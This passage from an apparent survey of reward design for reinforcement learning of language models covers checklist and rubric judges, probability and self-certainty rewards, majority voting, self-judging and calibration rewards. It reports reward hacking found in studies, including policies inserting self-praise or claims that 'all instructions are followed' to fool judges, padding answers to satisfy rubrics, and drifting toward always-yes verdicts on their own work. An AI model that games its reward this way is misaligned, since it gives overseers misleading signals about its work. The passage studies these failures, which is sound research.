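| 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Partial credit helps with a response that meets two requirements. Its expected score is 0.519, so the squared bias is 0.269. Adding the variance bound of 0.05 gives 0.319, which is below 0.338. For a response that meets four requirements, the expected score is 0.755 and the squared bias alone is 0.570. Here the bias outweighs the lower variance, as it would for any number of items if the response met 80% of them.

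Dash and colleagues report that the bias condition, which leaves out the variance, holds for 81.5% of the sampled responses. For a wrong response, the condition is (a′ − f′) · Δ ≤ f − f′, which with this judge limits the gap to 0.09. A wrong response that meets even one requirement in ten exceeds this limit. The 81.5% must therefore be almost all right responses and responses that meet no requirement, so the guarantee hardly covers the incomplete responses that partial credit is meant for.

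The theorem is probably too pessimistic for GRPO, however, because it counts a constant offset in the scores as an error, and mean-centring removes such offsets. GRPO depends on how reliably right answers outscore wrong ones within a group. With the rates above, a right response outscores one that misses a single item by 0.118 on average under the checklist and by 0.139 under the holistic verdict. The noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.15 under the checklist and 0.49 under the holistic verdict, so the checklist separates the two responses far more reliably.

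Requiring all five items to pass separates complete answers from near misses about as well as the fraction does, with an average difference of 0.34 and noise of about 0.44. The improvement in separating them comes from judging the items separately, and partial credit adds nothing. Partial credit matters in groups without a complete answer, and it matters a great deal there if training divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, when one response in eight meets three requirements and the others meet two, the best one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer among eight gets under binary reward.

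### Training on checklists

To test the method, Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B with GRPO for 500 steps, using 56,339 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The prompts contain constraints on things like length, keywords and format. A program can check these exactly, but training used only checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 and verdicts from a language-model judge. They evaluated the model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with the same types of constraints and exact checks.

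The untrained policy scored 73.9%. Training on the exact checks raised this to 88.9%, and the learned rewards got most of the way there:

| Reward | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of checklist items passed | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| One holistic verdict | 80.8% | 85.6% |

The checklist's 3.4-point lead with the smaller judge disappears with the larger one. The measured error rates suggest that this is because the larger judge is better at holistic verdicts, which the checklist doesn't need, but not at judging single items. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong responses rose from 0.14 with the smaller judge to 0.26 with the larger one for holistic verdicts, but barely changed for single items, from 0.59 to 0.57.

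With 541 prompts, a gap of up to about 4.5 points between the two policies could be due to chance if their errors are independent. Each score also comes from the best run in a sweep of learning rates. The holistic judge may be better than its measured rates imply. Dash and colleagues describe a response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* as science fiction. It passes the exact checks for the number of books and the closing phrase, but a judge might reject it because critics often class these novels as political fiction. The measurement counts such a rejection as a false negative, even though it is reasonable.

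The quality of the checklist mattered as well. A checklist can omit a requirement, put two into one question, or add one that the user never made, such as "Is the response engaging?" Such faults are rubric errors, a rubric being a checklist whose items (its criteria) may carry different weights. A wrong verdict on an item is a judge error. Dash and colleagues separated the two by varying the checklist and the judge independently, with these IFEval scores after 200 steps:

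| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| True constraints from the dataset | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Exact checks reached 87.2% at the same point. With the smaller judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true constraints added 3.5 points, and replacing the judge's verdicts with exact ones added another 1.3. With the larger judge, the gains were 2.6 and 0.6. Checklist errors therefore lowered the score more than judge errors did, even though these constraints are unusually easy to write down.

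A weak enough judge cancelled the benefit altogether. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists and a frozen copy of the untrained policy as judge, the score stayed at 73.8%. (Updating the judge along with the policy adds another problem, because the model can then raise its reward by approving more.)

### Partial credit against all-or-nothing

These experiments compare a checklist with a holistic verdict, so they change both whether the judge sees the items separately and whether incomplete answers earn credit. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) varied only the credit for incomplete answers. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts with several instructions, using a judge they had fine-tuned on human verdicts for single criteria. The test score is the share of responses that meet every criterion.

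| Reward | Reported average |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.4% |
| 1 if all criteria pass, otherwise 0 | 58.1% |
| Fraction of criteria passed | 53.6% |
| Average of the two rewards | 55.7% |

The all-or-nothing reward did best. The order of the mixed and fractional rewards is uncertain, because the three category scores listed for the mixed reward average 52.8%, not 55.7%. He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward keeps the policy focused on meeting every criterion, which is also what the test measures, and that errors on single criteria may add noise to the fractional reward.

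The policy's initial performance probably matters too. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts, so if the training prompts were similar, many groups would have contained both complete and incomplete answers. Partial credit is more useful when complete answers are rare.

### Judge errors during training

IFEval's rule-based checks would have exposed a policy that had only learned to raise its judge's scores, but medical advice and scientific explanations have no such checks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on weighted rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

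The exploitation rate, computed every 25 steps, is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Since the training judge and the panel apply the same rubric to the same response, the rate measures judge error alone.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
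|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share does not by itself prove that the policy was exploiting the judge. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits reflect real progress, so judge errors make up a larger share of them even if the number of errors stays constant. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

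The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types were nearly the same. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim or a mention of the general topic. Criteria that require two things account for most of the first type, so splitting them in the rubric might prevent some judge errors.

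Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubric fixed and deliberately introduced judge error by adding 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training on HealthBench prompts without the bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. Judge error alone can therefore leave a policy worse than before training.

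He et al. saw the same behaviour, which they had not deliberately introduced. Their policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-evaluation and one against responses that end abruptly, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

A more general remedy is to keep changing which criteria count toward the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They used the same remaining criteria for all rollouts in a group so that the scores were comparable. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the responses to test prompts.

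On medical rubrics without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Removing half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

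### Rubric errors that a better judge leaves in place

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three-model panel compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

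The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was on correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became 2.8 times as long. Even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will reward a policy for adding material.

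The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for the comparison without rubrics. The panel had to score conciseness and mark down long lists with several errors, which counts against the style that the rubrics encouraged. These instructions don't explain the lower factual scores as easily. Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction in their survey and conclude that a better judge fixes only judge error. They also cite a comparison in which a policy scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with them.

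Even well-chosen criteria can train a policy to give worse answers if the reward simply adds them up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics. It used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge both coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were never used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

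| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must pass together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Under a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so easy criteria can make up for a hard one that the response misses. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

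Grouping the criteria changes what each one is worth. If a group counts only when all of its criteria pass, and the policy meets them independently, then a small rise in the chance of meeting criterion i raises the expected reward in proportion to

(weight of the group) × (product of the chances of meeting the other criteria in it)

In a group of three criteria, meeting one adds an expected 0.25 of the group's weight to the reward if the policy meets each of the other two half the time, and 0.81 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Meeting an easy criterion therefore earns little unless the policy usually meets the rest of its group. Strict success is the extreme case, with all criteria in one group. When the researchers tested this, about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards, and coverage fell to 33.5.

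Grading itself does not seem to have caused the collapse. One overall graded score did as well as the rewritten groups, and giving those groups partial credit on four levels instead of a yes or no left appropriateness at 36.3. In all these versions, no criterion earns a reward by itself. Weng and colleagues add a judge's overall mark to their checklist scores for a related reason, since scoring criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of a response interact. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if the response fails an essential criterion.

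None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. The groups are still added together, so a policy can still raise its reward by writing more. In a separate comparison across four domains, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing.

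## Scores computed from the trained model itself

Checklists still need a judge to mark them, but some methods compute the reward from the policy itself, using the probability it gives to a known answer, its confidence in its own text, or its judgments of its own responses. This avoids running a second model. But every update then changes the scorer as well as the answers, so the reward can rise either because the answers improve or because answers of the same quality score higher.

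### The probability of a known answer

The method VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, starts from an exact-match reward. The policy writes some reasoning z for a question x, then an answer y, and earns 1 if y is identical to the reference answer y\*. Averaged over all the answers the policy might write after the same reasoning, the reward is

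Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y\*] = π(y\* | x, z)

VeriFree uses the policy's probability of writing the reference answer as the reward. The policy writes only the reasoning. The training code then appends the reference answer, computes the probability of each of its tokens in a single pass, and multiplies these probabilities to get the reward. If exactly one string counts as correct, the expected update is the same as under exact match. The update's variance is lower because the reward uses the answer's probability instead of a sampled answer, just as a judge's probability is less noisy than a sampled verdict.

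With Rᵢ = π(y\* | x, zᵢ) for rollout i, the update is

(1/G) Σ [Aᵢ ∇ log π(zᵢ | x) + Rᵢ ∇ log π(y\* | x, zᵢ)]

where Aᵢ is Rᵢ minus the average reward of the other rollouts, without standard-deviation division. The first term reinforces reasoning that makes the reference likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, with more weight where the reference was already likely. Two earlier methods gave the second term a fixed weight of 1, which Zhou and colleagues suspect of teaching bad reasoning. If a rollout concludes that 7 apples remain and the reference is 6, a fixed weight still pushes the policy to write 6 after that conclusion. VeriFree's weight would be close to zero.

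This reward depends on the probability of the reference, so it rises only if the policy becomes more likely to write the reference, which exact match also measures. Greater confidence in general does not raise it.

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with Dr. GRPO, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as its verifier. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests that cover many academic subjects.

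| Test | Policy size | Untrained | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7B | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| SuperGPQA | 4B | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| SuperGPQA | 8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree, which needs no verifier, did about as well as the verifier runs or slightly better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of graded scores, because the verifier runs also penalised badly formatted answers and answers that were longer or shorter than the reference.

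### Averaging the token probabilities

Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. With longer answers, one unlikely token can push the product close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the product with the mean of the token probabilities. In the paper's example, the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

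The mean no longer equals the expected exact-match reward. In the first case, the policy would generate the reference less than 1% of the time, yet the reasoning scores 0.54 because the code has already supplied the first token, so the later tokens score well.

RLPR (Reinforcement Learning with Reference Probability Reward) makes two further changes. Some references are easy to guess from the question alone, so the method computes a base score r′, the mean token probability of the reference without any reasoning. The reward is the improvement over r′, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

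r̂ = clip(r − r′, 0, 1)

Subtracting the base score r′ has no effect under group comparison, because it is the same for every rollout in a group and mean-centring would remove it anyway. Only the clipping has an effect. It gives a reward of 0 to every rollout whose reasoning made the reference less likely than it was with no reasoning, so the method can't rank these rollouts against each other. For example, if r′ is 0.5 and four rollouts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, their rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first two are tied.

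The other change drops prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, with a threshold that follows the recent average. Wang and colleagues' variance filter for agents works on the same principle.

Yu and colleagues trained policies from three model families on general, non-mathematical questions. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, three of them mathematical. The model-verifier row gives results for a policy that another team trained, and the VeriFree row gives results for Yu and colleagues' reproduction.

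| Reward | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Rule | 25.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| Model verifier | – | – | 52.0% |
| VeriFree | – | – | 49.4% |
| RLPR | 26.0% | 42.3% | 53.6% |

The margin over the rule is small for two of the three models. Switching from the mean back to the whole-sequence likelihood cut Qwen's accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Long references probably caused this drop, since VeriFree reached 47.6% with a likelihood reward and short references. Removing either the base score or the filter lowered accuracy by just under 3 points.

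### Agreement with human labels and the problem of paraphrases

To measure the quality of the reward itself, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical questions. They then computed the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one to the same question, with ties counting as half. On the general questions, the rule reached 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. Gupta and Joshi report about 0.90 for RLPR's probability reward.

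For a binary verifier, this area equals (1 + J)/2, so 0.61 corresponds to a J of only about 0.22 and 0.69 to about 0.38. On mathematics the rule already reached 0.95, which left little room for improvement. Another model had written the responses, and the scoring models were not being trained. The 0.90 therefore measures how well the probability works as a fixed scorer, and does not show whether it would work as well while the policy changes.

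Gupta and Joshi also report a complaint that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Suppose the reference is "8/5". One rollout's reasoning is sound and always leads to a right answer, which the policy writes as "1.6" with probability 0.9 and as "8/5" with probability 0.1. Another rollout's reasoning is flawed and leads to "8/5" with probability 0.2 and to a wrong answer otherwise. VeriFree rewards the flawed reasoning twice as much as the sound reasoning.

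Correct paraphrases can thus be false negatives, scored low because of their wording, and a policy can reduce these errors by learning the references' style. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the right answer to a mathematics training set, accuracy improved slightly. The effect could well be larger for answers written in ordinary sentences, which have many more equivalent forms.

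A probability reward can also supplement a rule-based reward. Yu and colleagues argue that if the reference answer is 200, then 199 is a better answer than 1, but a binary check marks both wrong. In mathematics training, adding the probability reward to a rule-based one raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8%, but lowered it from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems.

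### Confidence without a reference

Without a reference answer, the policy's probabilities can only show how sure it is of its own text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty as the only reward. For a response o with |o| tokens, it is

(1/|o|) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position i, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far the two are apart. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score has no upper limit, and nothing in it depends on whether the answer is right.

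The method relies on confident answers being correct more often than unconfident ones. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using self-certainty as the reward in GRPO's usual advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%; GRPO with correctness rewards reached 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark outside the training data, self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while correctness rewards lowered it to 8.5%.

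Zhao and colleagues then computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The score is an average over tokens, so easy, predictable text probably raised it. This did not happen in runs of about 150 steps when the current policy computed the score.

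He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards that need no reference answers. In these longer runs, accuracy rose at first and then fell with all five rewards, and changing the settings almost always affected only when the decline began. Even when they combined the most stable settings they had found, the policy collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

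The rewards failed in different ways. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response favoured very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average entropy (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Results declined more slowly when self-certainty was the reward.

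### Majority votes collapse too

One of the five rewards, majority voting, was binary. A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. Performance also declined under this reward, about as slowly as under self-certainty, so a graded scale cannot be the whole cause of the collapse. Both rewards reinforce outputs the policy already tends to produce, with no outside evidence that those outputs are correct.

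He and colleagues worked out this effect for majority voting with a KL penalty of strength β. If p is the share of the policy's probability on the majority answer, the best policy for the current reward has

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If each round reaches its optimum, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1, a share of 40% would become 64%, then 83%, then 93%, as long as the majority answer never changed. A single gradient step moves the policy only part of the way to that optimum. In the limit, the policy always gives the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is right. He et al. call this sharpening the initial distribution.

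Early in training, the reward can look accurate even when its labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the most common answer to a question is wrong and makes up 20% of the rollouts, another 5% are right, and the remaining 75% are other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 20% and wrongly gives nothing to the 5%, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But it rewards none of the right answers and about 21% of the wrong ones, so J is about −0.21 on this question. Training then moves the policy towards the most common wrong answer. When 95% of the rollouts give that answer, nearly all the rewards are wrong.

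Results over whole datasets are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another group's run, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

Graded scores may still make a difference once the policy consistently gives the same answer. If every rollout in a group has the same answer, majority voting produces no update, but self-certainty still gives the rollouts slightly different scores, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

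Stability also depended on the starting model and the amount of data. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but a Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems makes the policy assign more probability to its answers to those problems without changing it much on others.

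They also trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, so the rewards mostly reinforced wrong answers. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved. Some of the early gain from these rewards must therefore come from something other than learning which answers are right. He and colleagues cite other work that attributes early gains to learning the expected output format.

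### The policy as its own judge

A policy can also give explicit verdicts on its own responses. The checklist method of Dash and colleagues normally uses a separate judge, but they also tested a version called Soft-SVeRL in which the policy marks its own checklists. Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The policy increasingly answered yes to almost every checklist item, whether or not the response met the requirement. They call this always-yes collapse.

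They give two reasons for it. A model tends to produce the kinds of response that it also overrates, so its errors as a judge are concentrated on exactly the responses it has to mark. The shared parameters also create a second way to raise the reward. If R(y) is the score that the policy as judge gives to response y, the expected reward changes by

∇ Σ_y π(y) R(y) = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) ∇R(y)

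The first term makes well-scored responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses the policy already gives, and would be zero if the judge were fixed. A standard GRPO step treats each score as a fixed number, so it omits the second term. The step still changes the judge, because the policy and the judge share parameters. Mean-centring does not correct a drift towards approval, because it cancels any rise shared by all responses to a prompt.

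Once nearly every item passes, the few "no" verdicts determine the update. If seven of eight responses get full marks and one loses a single item, GRPO penalises that response as strongly as it would a lone wrong answer under binary reward. If the "no" was a mistake, the policy moves away from a response that was no worse than the rest. This might help explain why performance fell so far below its starting point instead of levelling off.

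The score stayed at 73.8% when the judge was a frozen copy of the initial policy, so updating the judge was harmful here. In Zhao and colleagues' self-certainty runs, by contrast, the policy exploited the frozen scorer and not the updated one.

Dash and colleagues added several safeguards:

- The policy votes several times on each item, which reduces the noise in the verdicts.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where its votes largely agree.
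- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on items that received at least one yes in responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.0% |

The total gain of 3.1 points could be due to chance on a test of this size. These runs also stopped after 100 steps, so they do not show whether the safeguards would have kept working for the 400 steps of the collapsed run. The same policy had reached between 84% and 85% after 500 steps of training with external judges.

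Self-judging worked better for He and colleagues on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above one half. They interpret the drop as the policy trying to exploit its own verdicts. Accuracy under an exact check kept rising, going from just over 60% to more than 80% with a version of Qwen3-1.7B that could already follow instructions.

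Checking whether an expression equals 24 is much easier than finding one that does, and the answer is unambiguous. Judging whether a response meets a loosely worded requirement is more error-prone. Even on Countdown, the base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A policy's confidence can be part of the reward without being an incentive to sound sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy write an answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. A check against the reference sets c to 1 if the answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

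R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence receives −0.81.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

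For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the policy states 0.3, and −0.27 if it states 0.9. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The policy can therefore raise its expected reward only by answering correctly more often or by stating its chances more accurately. Self-certainty has no penalty term like (q − p)², so it rewards higher confidence regardless of the chance of being right.

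Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an honest policy would receive a reward of −p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A policy could therefore get the best possible reward by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. Suppose the logarithmic score, c · log q + (1 − c) · log(1 − q), replaces the Brier term. With an even chance of being right, a policy that reports its confidence honestly gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. Deliberately wrong answers therefore get a higher average reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that combining correctness with a scoring rule works if the rule's penalties are suitably bounded, as the Brier score's are.

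They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified version of GRPO, once on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on mathematics problems. The calibration errors below are for the stated confidence.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
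| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The model's stated confidences became far more accurate, with little loss in correct answers. On six other datasets, the policy trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the correctness reward.

A later comparison found a much larger loss of accuracy. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained with the Brier reward was 9.9 points less accurate than one trained on correctness alone. For the latter policy, a small separate network estimated confidence. It took the policy's internal states as input and was trained on the same rollouts. Its calibration error was 0.096, slightly lower than the Brier-trained policy's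 0.105.

The proof establishes which answer and confidence have the highest expected reward, but it doesn't address how well training finds them. Ni and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers and training for accurate confidence interfere with each other because both change the same parameters. The reward also applies to the whole rollout. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each earns −q², so the update favours the rollout with the lowest stated confidence. This teaches the model to express doubt, but it also reinforces that rollout's wrong reasoning.

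The protection against inflated confidence depends on an outside check setting c. If the policy judged its own answers, it could set both c and q to 1 and earn the maximum reward for any answer. If a flawed verifier set c, p would be the chance that the verifier accepts the answer rather than the chance that the answer is right, and a policy that had learned to fool the verifier would earn the most by stating full confidence.

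## Step-by-step scores when every attempt fails

When every answer in a group is wrong, a correctness reward scores them all the same, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that, in a training run with 16 rollouts per prompt, such groups made up nearly 45% of all groups early on and about 35% at the end. Agents are especially prone to all-wrong groups because they may take dozens of actions before they succeed or fail. Many designers therefore add graded scores for individual steps, so that some failures score higher than others. The results range from modest gains to a success rate of zero.

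### A reward for predicting the next observation

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the worst results. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, gives a command and reads what happened, for up to 50 steps. It earns a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and loses 0.1 for each invalid command.

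At each step, the agent also predicts some features of the next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects. A rule compares the prediction with the actual observation and computes an accuracy Φₜ between 0 and 1. The extra reward for step t is

λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1 in most runs. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the extra rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀). This is never more than 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

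The formula resembles potential-based shaping, a classical method of adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. That guarantee does not apply here because it requires Φ to depend only on the state of the environment, and this Φ also depends on the policy's own predictions.

The limit of 0.1 offers no protection either, because the training code treats every step as a separate sample with its own reward. It pools all the steps from four attempts at the same task, up to 200 samples, and computes one mean and one standard deviation for the pool, without using the episode total. Φₜ₋₁ is already fixed when the agent chooses step t, so the agent can raise that step's extra reward only by raising Φₜ. In effect, the difference formula rewards accurate prediction at every step.

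Pooling also allows much larger advantages. The code uses the sample standard deviation, so an advantage among n samples cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four samples and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 in all-fail groups.

### Why the coefficient cancels

Wang's first proposition explains why making λ smaller does not help. In a group where every attempt fails, all samples share the same task reward C. Let sᵢ be the change in accuracy for sample i and pᵢ its penalty for an invalid command. The reward is

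rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

Mean-centring removes C. Dividing the top and bottom of the advantage formula by λ then gives

Aᵢ = [(sᵢ − s̄) − (pᵢ − p̄)/λ] / [std(s − p/λ) + ε/λ]

where s̄ and p̄ are averages over the pool and ε is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. Write σ_s and σ_p for the standard deviations of s and p. If λσ_s is much larger than both σ_p and ε, the terms divided by λ are negligible, and

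Aᵢ → (sᵢ − s̄) / σ_s

The coefficient λ cancels because GRPO's advantages are scale-invariant and λ multiplies the only part of the reward that still varies. If the penalties dominate instead, the advantage approaches −(pᵢ − p̄)/σ_p, which does not contain λ either. λ matters only when the two spreads are of similar size.

Wang tested this with the 4-billion-parameter model over a tenfold range of coefficients. The last column shows the success rate averaged over the last six checks of a 150-step run.

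| λ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | – | 49.5% |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

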